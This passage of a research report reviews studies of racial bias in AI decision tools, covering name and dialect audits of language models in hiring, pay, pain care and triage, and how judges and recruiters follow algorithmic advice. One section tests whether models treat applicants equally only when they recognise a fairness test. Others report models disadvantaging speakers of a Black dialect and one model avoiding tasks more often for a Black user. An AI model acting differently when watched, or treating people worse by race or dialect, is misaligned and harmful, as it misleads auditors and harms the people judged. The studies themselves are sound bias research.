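About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted both the people and the positions affected. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who did not report their race tended to get different scores from those who did.

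A more serious gap is that nobody measured job performance. By the definitions used here, the large disparities the study found are biases only if the games fail to measure something that the work requires. An employer could argue that planning or processing speed matters in a finance job. The researchers had no data to test this, or to test whether another model would have chosen equally good staff with a smaller disparity. In the hospital study, laboratory results settled the equivalent question. For pymetrics, someone would have to compare the work of people hired despite low scores with that of people the models had recommended.

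The records also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and they end in December 2022, before current language models. Software that reads résumés may have other biases, because it processes names, schools and addresses, which the games did not use. It is also easier to examine, because experimenters can use paired tests.

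## Controlled experiments with language models

Economists ran paired tests on employers before researchers ran them on language models. In a paired test, only a sign of race, such as the name, differs. The experiment that Benjamin cites is from Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants of either race heard back.

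The later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters on large American companies found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Neither experiment isolates race completely, because a name can also suggest income, education or citizenship, but both give a human baseline to compare language models against.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), an early test of language models on résumés, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found a similar bias. They examined three models that turn texts into lists of numbers, which a computer uses to find the résumés closest to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons. Developers had tuned the models to match texts rather than to answer users, so the models may not have had the training that makes chatbots careful about race.

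### A reversal between GPT-3.5 and later models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview.

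GPT-3.5 Turbo, from May 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times, so it chose white-named candidates more often by 2.12 percentage points. If the name made no difference, chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names.

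| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| White names ahead by 2.12 points | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| No significant gap | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 mini |
| Black names ahead by about 0.4 points, which chance might explain in a test of fourteen models | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Black names ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3.5 397B, GLM-5.1 |
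| Black names ahead by 3.01 points | Llama 3.1 8B |

A gap in favour of Black names is still a bias, because the name has nothing to do with the job. But it is evidence against the claim that tools reproduce the inequality of their society, since American employers still prefer white names.

The "before" side of this comparison includes only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some other early tests had different results. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable racial bias in a few models, although its résumés differed in more than the name. Tamkin and colleagues, also in 2023, found that a model favoured women and minorities. The reversal may therefore reflect a difference between GPT-3.5 and its successors rather than a general change in models between 2023 and 2024.

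Gao and colleagues think post-training is the likely cause. It would explain why the gap between men and women shifted from favouring men in GPT-3.5 to favouring women in most later models. But they did not test any model before and after its post-training, and newer models also differ in size and training data. Size alone doesn't consistently explain much. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, and only the smaller one had a clear gap.

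The size of the gap is also hard to compare with the gap in human hiring. Gao and colleagues note that 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among applications to the same employer. But the same gap in percentage points is proportionally larger when callbacks are rare. If a model selected half of the Black-named candidates for callbacks, a gap of 2.12 points would mean only 4% more callbacks for white names, compared with 50% more in Boston and Chicago.

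### The same applicants, rated and ranked

A model might answer the same question differently depending on how researchers ask it. In a test of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If that held generally, Gao and colleagues, who asked a yes-or-no question, could have missed a bias that a ranking would reveal.

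Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same flip in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 397B and GPT-5.6 Terra. They put 40 names on each of twelve profiles per field and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants.

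None of the 36 comparisons between groups planned before data collection was significant after correction for false positives. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, about half the difference Lukk had found.

The two hiring tests had one model in common, Qwen3.5 397B. In Gao and colleagues' test, it favoured Black names by about one point, a gap that could disappear in an average over five models. The results are therefore compatible, and neither study found a preference for white names in a recent model.

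#### Whether the models spot the test

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four profiles that differed only in names from four racial groups, the models ranked them all equal every time. Models might treat applicants equally only when someone is obviously checking. When shown the request again afterwards and asked what it was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked profiles equal every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and they described 89% of those requests as fairness tests too. The models may have ranked the profiles equal because that is the correct answer when the texts are otherwise identical.

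To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four applicants profiles of different quality. They rotated the names so that, across many sets, each race appeared equally often with each level of profile quality and in each position on the list. No single request looked like a comparison of races, but averaging over all of them would still reveal a preference. When asked openly about these requests, the models called only 2% of them fairness tests.

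The disguised rankings showed no racial gap in hiring either. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. This is good evidence that the equal treatment was not just a response to being tested. The evidence is weaker for lending and triage, where the disguised rankings could have missed penalties of roughly 0.13 and 0.23 places.

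Being first on the list raised an applicant by 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest effect of any demographic group, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that position matters more than race. Older and smaller models can be much more affected by order. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small models choose which of two first names fitted a sentence better. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the name listed first as the one listed second. Race had the weakest effect of the factors they measured, and its direction varied between models. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically by surname could therefore disadvantage people whose surnames come late in the alphabet, whatever their race.

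#### Picking the better candidate

Equal treatment is of little use to an employer if the model can't tell a good application from a poor one. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés from 186 job descriptions so that they knew in advance how a model should judge each pair. In some pairs, one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, and larger and newer models generally did better than smaller and older ones.

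In other pairs, the candidates were equally qualified but the wording differed. The correct answer was to choose neither, but the models did not reliably do this. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women. The perfect ties that Vohra and Ravikiran observed may therefore depend on the texts being identical, which they almost never are in practice.

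### Salaries

A tool that invites equal numbers of people from each group to interview could still suggest different pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They added names and other details that often reveal someone's background, such as membership of an association. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for each version.

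Every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%, although wording such as "decisive" or "empathetic" accounted for part of this gap. The effect of race was less consistent. The researchers compared every pair of racial groups within each sex, making 30 comparisons per model. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, 19 of these were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the white and Native American versions lowest.

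This result also doesn't fit a simple preference for white applicants, but it is weak evidence about race. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models identified only 8% of the white versions as white, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. The added details also differed between groups. For instance, an Asian version mentioned a language, while a white version mentioned a university alumni network. A model might set higher pay for a second language regardless of the applicant's race.

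### Patients in pain

Doctors in the United States give racial minorities less pain treatment than white patients, and models learn partly from what doctors write. In 2021, Q-Pain tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on invented cases and found that they treated patients differently by race and sex. This supports the idea that early models had absorbed some bias, and unlike the hiring result, it doesn't depend on GPT-3.5.

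In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) repeated the test in November 2026 on 17 models, using the Q-Pain cases and six new ones. They described the patient as Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, or gave only a name, and compared each answer with the answer for an otherwise identical white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference in the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points on a pain scale from 0 to 10.

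Six differences did remain statistically significant under a narrower correction, applied to smaller sets of results from each model, and all six favoured Black patients. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The opioid results were less precise than the pain-rating results, and in some comparisons they did not rule out a gap of up to 16 points.

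Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Young and Matthews also measured how often this happened. When they repeated an identical request, Ministral-3, a small model, changed its decision on a strong opioid in 17% of cases. When they also changed the patient's race or sex, the figure was 19%. Almost all of that 19% is therefore noise, which an auditor who hadn't tested repeated requests might mistake for bias.

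A hospital's choice of model would affect the dose far more than the patient's race would. The share of white men assigned the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

An early version of the experiment included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models in that trial repeated the number every time, and the other two usually did. The researchers removed the rating because a model that only copies a number has no chance to show bias. A hospital tool that found a pain score in the notes would probably copy it too, along with any bias in how staff had recorded it.

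The results for triage are less reassuring. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked open models how urgently 352 children in an emergency department needed care. They then added one fact, such as the child's race, and asked again, with an instruction to ignore such facts. One model, MedGemma 27B Text, changed its answer about 72% of the time when the added fact concerned race or language.

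A change of answer is not necessarily a racial bias. The study gives separate figures by race for only two models:

| Share of children whose urgency changed | After adding "white" | After adding "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| The same model after further training on triage cases | 4.8% | 4.3% |

In the original Qwen model, the difference between the two labels was about 11 children. Adding any label did much more harm than the choice of label. But Aljohani and colleagues also describe a larger test by Omar and colleagues, which used 1,000 emergency cases and nine models and found medically unjustified differences by race. The absence of bias in the pain cases therefore doesn't show that all medical advice is unbiased.

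### Dialect in place of a name

Chatbot users seldom state their race, but their English may reveal it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched guise method from linguistics. In the original version, one speaker records a passage in two dialects, and listeners who think they are hearing two people judge each one, so any difference in their judgements must come from the dialect.

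Hofmann and colleagues gave language models written texts and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The texts came in pairs, some with the same meaning and others with different meanings. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". These associations were closer to the stereotypes that white Americans reported in the 1930s than to those in later surveys, and on average were even more negative than the 1930s stereotypes. When the researchers asked the same models explicitly about African Americans, most models gave answers more positive than any recorded from people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive for African Americans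 but all negative for the dialect.

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and rarely with those that require a degree, such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials, they were more likely to convict a defendant who spoke African American English, and more likely to choose the death penalty for a murderer whose statement was in the dialect.

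Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the model was biased against non-standard English in general, using Appalachian English, a dialect of the mostly white Appalachian region, and texts full of random errors. Neither explained the results. The effect also grew when a text contained more features of African American English, as one would expect if the model was responding to the dialect itself.

The experiment still differs from an actual job application. A model shown only how somebody writes about a bad dream has no sensible basis for choosing their profession, so it may rely on stereotypes that it would not use if it had a résumé. The risk tool in the earlier example had the same problem, because it had little information beyond a person's group.

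#### Two tests from 2026

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English versions with the same meaning. Three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

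They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the differences followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.6 would mean the standard version scored higher in about 73% of pairs.

When the models scored tweets one at a time, the gap (*d*) was between 0.59 and 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was, and less than 0.2 for determination. Most other gaps were small to medium, but nearly all disadvantaged the dialect. Some of this may be a judgement about formality, since "articulate" and "sophisticated" partly describe a style of English. But formality is a poor explanation for lower intelligence scores when both tweets have the same meaning.

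Showing the models both versions together generally increased the bias, raising the average *d* for DeepSeek-V3 by 52%. Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found that side-by-side ranking made no difference for names. Using a model to rank written answers may therefore give an employer more biased results than having it mark each answer separately.

In side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model showed larger gaps when the request stated which tweet was in which dialect. Kondapally and colleagues point out that this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models gave positive answers when race was mentioned explicitly. The tests are not quite equivalent, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing.

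Haq and Saldías, who found fewer refusals for requests in dialect than in standard English, also tested what happens when users state their race. They introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked in sales, then asked each model to complete a sentence from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the Black user than for the white one. Only 2% of the failures were outright refusals. In most of the others, the model avoided the task, for example by asking for the full request. The other model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused anyone.

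Here a stated race led to worse service than the dialect did. This result isn't directly comparable with Hofmann and colleagues' apparently opposite one, because completing a sentence for someone is different from judging that person. The comparison between stated race and dialect is also less well controlled than the one between Black and white users, because the dialect requests left out the introduction about working in sales, which could itself have caused some of the refusals.

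### Associations that a direct question misses

Psychologists measure hidden bias by seeing how readily people pair words with groups. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted this for language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They had a model sort a list of words between two names that suggest different groups, and checked whether it assigned more of the negative words to one name. They also asked it to make decisions about two people, such as which should lead a workshop.

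Models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes. But in the word-sorting test, they were biased in every category that Bai and colleagues examined, most strongly by race. Larger models tended to be more biased than smaller ones, so better general performance did not remove the bias.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies the same kind of test to medicine. In one example, ChatGPT-4o had to say which of two patients, John or Marcus, would follow medical advice. It chose John, whose name suggested a white man, though the prompt included no information about either patient's behavior. Across all the tests, which covered race and several other characteristics, 66.4% of valid decisions put the disadvantaged group in the worse position, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

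These tests force a choice that a sensible person would refuse to make. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models call applicants equal, and the models always did so when the profiles were identical. A forced choice is better at detecting a faint association, but it can't show that the association would persist when the model has real information about the two people, as a doctor's software usually does from a medical record. A faint association could matter more in a tool that must rank a hundred similar applicants and take the top ten, because the tool has to separate people who are nearly equal.

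### Whether post-training removed the bias

The name tests suggest that post-training removed the bias that models learned from their text, but the tests of dialect and hidden associations suggest that it removed only the part that a name or a label reveals. Llama 3.1 8B is the most useful case for choosing between these explanations because it was tested both ways. Of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues examined, it favoured Black names the most. Yet it also gave tweets in African American English lower scores than tweets with the same meaning in standard English. That combination would be hard to explain if post-training had removed all of the model's negative associations with Black people.

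In several later models the gap is reversed and favours Black names, whereas removing a bias should leave no gap. It seems more likely that post-training taught these models to respond favourably to certain signs of race, and that this outweighs whatever they had learned before. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in moral choices between people. It measures the share of answers that moved in favour of a group's members minus the share that moved against them. For most models, this net figure fell when names replaced explicit group labels.

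Post-training could add to the bias against a dialect. During this stage, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models tended to give lower scores to texts in African American English. Filters that remove dialect from training data might also contribute by leaving a model with few ordinary examples of it.

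There is also evidence against this view. Young and Matthews found almost no difference in pain ratings between stating the patient's race and giving only a name. Haq and Saldías found that dialect improved Gemma's service. The disagreement between name tests and dialect tests might also come from the tasks rather than the signals, because Gao and colleagues gave the models a candidate's whole career while Kondapally and colleagues gave them a single tweet.

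The best way to separate the effect of the signal from that of the task is to hold the task constant. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated race as signals of the same group, using the same questions about health, salaries and law. According to Young and Matthews's summary, the signals changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the apparent bias varied in size and direction. Finding no bias with names therefore doesn't rule it out with dialect, though the result doesn't show that dialect always produces more bias.

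These experiments support a limited version of the claim that the bias persists. Post-training has largely ended the preference for white names and has reversed it in some models, but several models still treated writing in a Black dialect as a sign of lower ability. The dialect evidence is older, and none of the dialect tests described here included GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, so the newest models might have lost this bias too. Researchers can look for it more directly by editing a model's internals.

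### Applicants who differ in more than a name

A paired test can't detect bias that works through the rest of the application. A tool that followed the rule in the earlier example, refusing anyone with more than $5,000 of debt, would pass every paired test because changing an applicant's name would never change its decision. Yet in that example the rule turned away twice as many reliable Black tenants as white ones. Mary Louis's complaint about SafeRent concerned debts and vouchers, so a test that changed only her name might have found nothing wrong.

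Companies also use models differently from how researchers test them. Vohra and Ravikiran wrote short instructions and mostly switched off the models' reasoning modes, while a vendor may add pages of instructions, information about the employer and its own cut-off score. Such additions can greatly affect the results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked in a simple test but failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job. The gap in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. By comparison, the largest gaps Gao and colleagues measured were 3 points by race and 5.8 points by sex.

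The invented cases also limit the results. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve profiles in each field, and most of the tests used American English and American names. A Canadian employer who receives applications in French, or a clinic whose patients include Indigenous people, would learn little from them about its own tool. Even a vendor that repeated the tests on its finished product would learn only what the software recommends, not whether recruiters follow a biased recommendation.

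## Studies of the people who use the tools

Recruiters, judges and social workers usually see a tool's recommendation and then make the decision themselves. If they trust the recommendation because it comes from a machine, they will pass on any bias in it. If they follow it for some groups and overrule it for others, they may remove a bias or create one.

### Less anger at an algorithm than at a person

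*Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review, cites several works suggesting that people may consider algorithms more objective and neutral than humans. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people still judge an algorithm more leniently when they know it has discriminated. Americans recruited online read about an imaginary technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that an algorithm had given women's applications low ratings, and half read that a human resources specialist had. In the first study, 230 people rated the algorithm or the specialist from 0 to 100.

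| | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Had a prejudiced motive | 54 | 72 |

The participants did not think the algorithm was neutral, but they rated it twice as objective as a person who had done the same thing, even after reading that an audit had found discrimination.

In a second study of 770 people, anger, outrage and disgust averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a small to medium difference (*d* = 0.42). The first 240 recruits had not shown a significant difference in outrage, so the team registered a plan to recruit more. Adding people after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely, but the finding held under a stricter statistical test. Two replications on racial discrimination found effects of 0.80 among 122 people and 0.39 among 240. A British sample of 1,503 people,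 who read about sex discrimination, showed a smaller effect of 0.26.

Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a person. The difference was largest among those who thought they knew more about AI than most Norwegians.

The evidence that a company escapes blame by using an algorithm is less clear. In a third study, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that didn't (24 compared with 11). After they heard about it, anger was about the same in both groups (65 and 60). In a fourth study, people judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm, but gave it less credit when its algorithm favoured women.

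*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants in total, in which people thought an algorithm had more of a sexist motive than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, found that people were equally likely to consider a decision unbiased whether or not an algorithm was involved. They cared more about whether the decision had turned out well. People therefore do not consistently excuse algorithms, and their reactions may depend on details of the scenario.

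In the hiring experiments, the researchers told participants that discrimination had occurred, but someone like Mary Louis, who gets a score without an explanation, first has to suspect discrimination.

### Spotting one's own bias in a machine

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments on whether people notice bias in ratings. Carey Morewedge, one of the researchers, describes them in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings using relevant facts, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant detail. In the test of racial bias, the irrelevant detail was a name implying that the host was Black or white.

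Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers explained the possible bias, for example that guests are less likely to rent from hosts with distinctively African American names, and asked how much it had influenced the ratings. People saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. They did so even when the two sets of ratings were identical and only the description differed, and also when accurate judgements earned a cash bonus.

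Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves by their intentions. A manager who remembers hiring on merit sees no prejudice in those decisions, but may notice that an algorithm trained on them picked only white men. In a final experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought an algorithm had produced them, and their corrections reduced the bias.

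These results suggest that an algorithm does not always hide discrimination from its users. But although participants saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, they saw no more than in other people's. They also knew which bias to look for. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment with 260 people, about 60% of those who received biased recommendations did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it.

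### Choosing the candidates the tool prefers

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how people respond to a biased recommendation. They gave 528 Americans four minutes to read five applicants' résumés and asked them to choose three to interview. Two qualified applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so an attentive participant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

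Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up. Some recommendations were neutral. Others matched or reversed the racial preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. In the most extreme versions, the supposed AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

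| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Entirely in favour of white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants who had treated the groups equally without the AI reproduced its bias almost exactly when that bias was moderate, and resisted it only a little when it was extreme. They followed the AI whichever group it favoured, so prejudice against one group can't explain their behaviour.

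A low opinion of the AI did little to reduce its influence. Participants who called its recommendations low in quality were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white applicants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though most participants had little and none took part as a professional recruiter. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a similar lack of awareness in other tasks. People thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

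The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a tool against their own judgement. Wilson and colleagues chose résumés of nearly equal quality, so participants could follow the AI without picking a clearly weaker candidate, and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. A recruiter who sees the tool reject an obviously stronger candidate might overrule it. But many real applicants are close to equal, and a tool that decides most ties in favour of one group can produce a large disparity.

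The three models that supplied the moderate bias are older than those that showed little or no preference for white names in the paired tests. People who defer to a newer model might treat applicants equally or slightly favor Black applicants.

### Correcting software and correcting people

If users follow tools this closely, fixing a tool could change many decisions at once. Kleinberg and colleagues make the related argument in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove, because investigators can examine the whole process that led to a decision.

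A manager who rejects a Black applicant can usually give a respectable reason, and may believe it. Nobody can test that manager by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's race changed, because the manager would remember the first one. An investigator can run thousands of these paired tests on software, and can also check which outcome the developer trained the model to predict and which people were in the training data.

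The hospital tool that predicted costs is the best example of bias that seems easier to correct in software than in people. Changing the outcome it was trained to predict removed most of the racial bias in its scores. A single cause of bias would probably be much harder to find and change in thousands of doctors. Wilson and colleagues tried a mild remedy on people, in which some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants. The test appeared to raise the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

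Kleinberg and colleagues add that the benefits depend on appropriate legal requirements. An investigator needs the model, the data and records of how the developer built the model, but Northpointe, for example, keeps the COMPAS formula secret. Without this access, an investigator may find it harder to examine software than to question a manager, whom a court can call as a witness.

### A simulation of bail decisions

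An algorithm that investigators can inspect may still be no better than the people it replaces. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to compare the two. They used records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a model to predict who would miss a court date if released before trial, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

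Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by comparing judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 12 of those 80 miss court. The model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. Because the lenient judge released all 90, court records show how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If only nine did, the model has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

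In the simulation, the model could cut missed court dates by about 25% without detaining more people, or cut detention by about 42% without more missed court dates. When the model detained as many people as the judges had, with no instruction about race, Black and Hispanic people made up about 90% of those in jail, compared with 89% under the judges. The researchers then narrowed the racial gap by making the model release every racial group at the same rate. This constraint reduced accuracy only slightly, and missed court dates still fell by about 23%.

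Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk. Part of this was racial bias, and part was statistical discrimination, which means using race as a guide to a person's likely behaviour.

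But the simulation assumes that the court obeys the model. Judges can ignore a recommendation, so the effect of a tool on racial inequality depends on the final decisions before and after its introduction. Some invented release rates show why testing the tool by itself is not enough:

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges before the tool | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
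| The tool's recommendations | 75% | 75% | none |
| Judges with the tool | 72% | 57% | 15 points |

An audit of these recommendations would find no disparity, yet the gap has grown by half because the judges overruled the tool more often for Black defendants. Black defendants are nevertheless better off than before, so whether the tool made the system fairer depends on whether the gap matters more than the number of people who stay in jail.

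### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky has used algorithms to score defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring sheet that the state introduced in March 2011. Defendants received 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 1 for a prior felony conviction and 1 for having no verified means of support. A score of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the risk level but not the score.

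About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without requiring money bail, a sum the defendant must pay to leave jail. In June 2011 the state legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for defendants at either level. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared changes in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who were covered by the recommendation, with changes for high-risk defendants. This helps separate the law's effect from anything else that altered bail decisions that year. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, in low- and moderate-risk cases.

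The method of calculating risk had not changed, so new predictions were not the main reason. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates in the 2025 version that the recommendation itself caused a 30–40% rise for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but they can't tell whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant could point to the legislature's advice.

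Albright found that the recommendation helped white defendants more, widening the gap between them and Black defendants with identical risk scores. The main reason was that judges with more Black defendants responded less to the advice, possibly because they thought it gave them less political cover. A gap can open this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 800 white and 200 Black defendants, another has the reverse, and both release 30% of each group without money bail. If the new advice leads judges in the first county to release 50% of everyone and judges in the second to release 35%, the combined rates become 47% for white defendants and 38% for Black defendants.

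The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the gap in Kentucky widened because judges more often ignored advice to be lenient when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. This is correct for the state as a whole, but it could suggest that individual judges treated similar people differently, which was not the main cause. Training each judge to treat similar defendants alike would not close a gap between counties. The racial finding is also less settled than the overall effect, because the abstract and introduction of the 2025 version no longer include it.

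Uneven adoption can have the same result outside the courts. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* studied a tool that suggests prices to Airbnb hosts. Among hosts who used it, the difference in revenue between white and Black hosts shrank by 71.3%. But Black hosts were much less likely to adopt it, so the difference among all hosts increased.

### Virginia's judges and the young

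Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies, aiming to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found no statewide change in racial disparity, but in the courts that relied most on the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants.

According to an abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to defendants with lower scores. These changes cancelled out, so total imprisonment did not fall. The abstract reports racial disparities in the scores and in how judges used them, since judges more often followed advice to be lenient when the defendant was white. These two disparities can add to each other, so the lack of a statewide change in racial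 disparity is surprising. Other changes in sentencing may have offset them, or their effect may have been too small to detect.

Judges sometimes depart from a tool's advice for reasons other than prejudice. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young defendants would have received harsher sentences. Being young raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. A judge who overrules the tool for this reason is pursuing a different goal from the one its developers chose.

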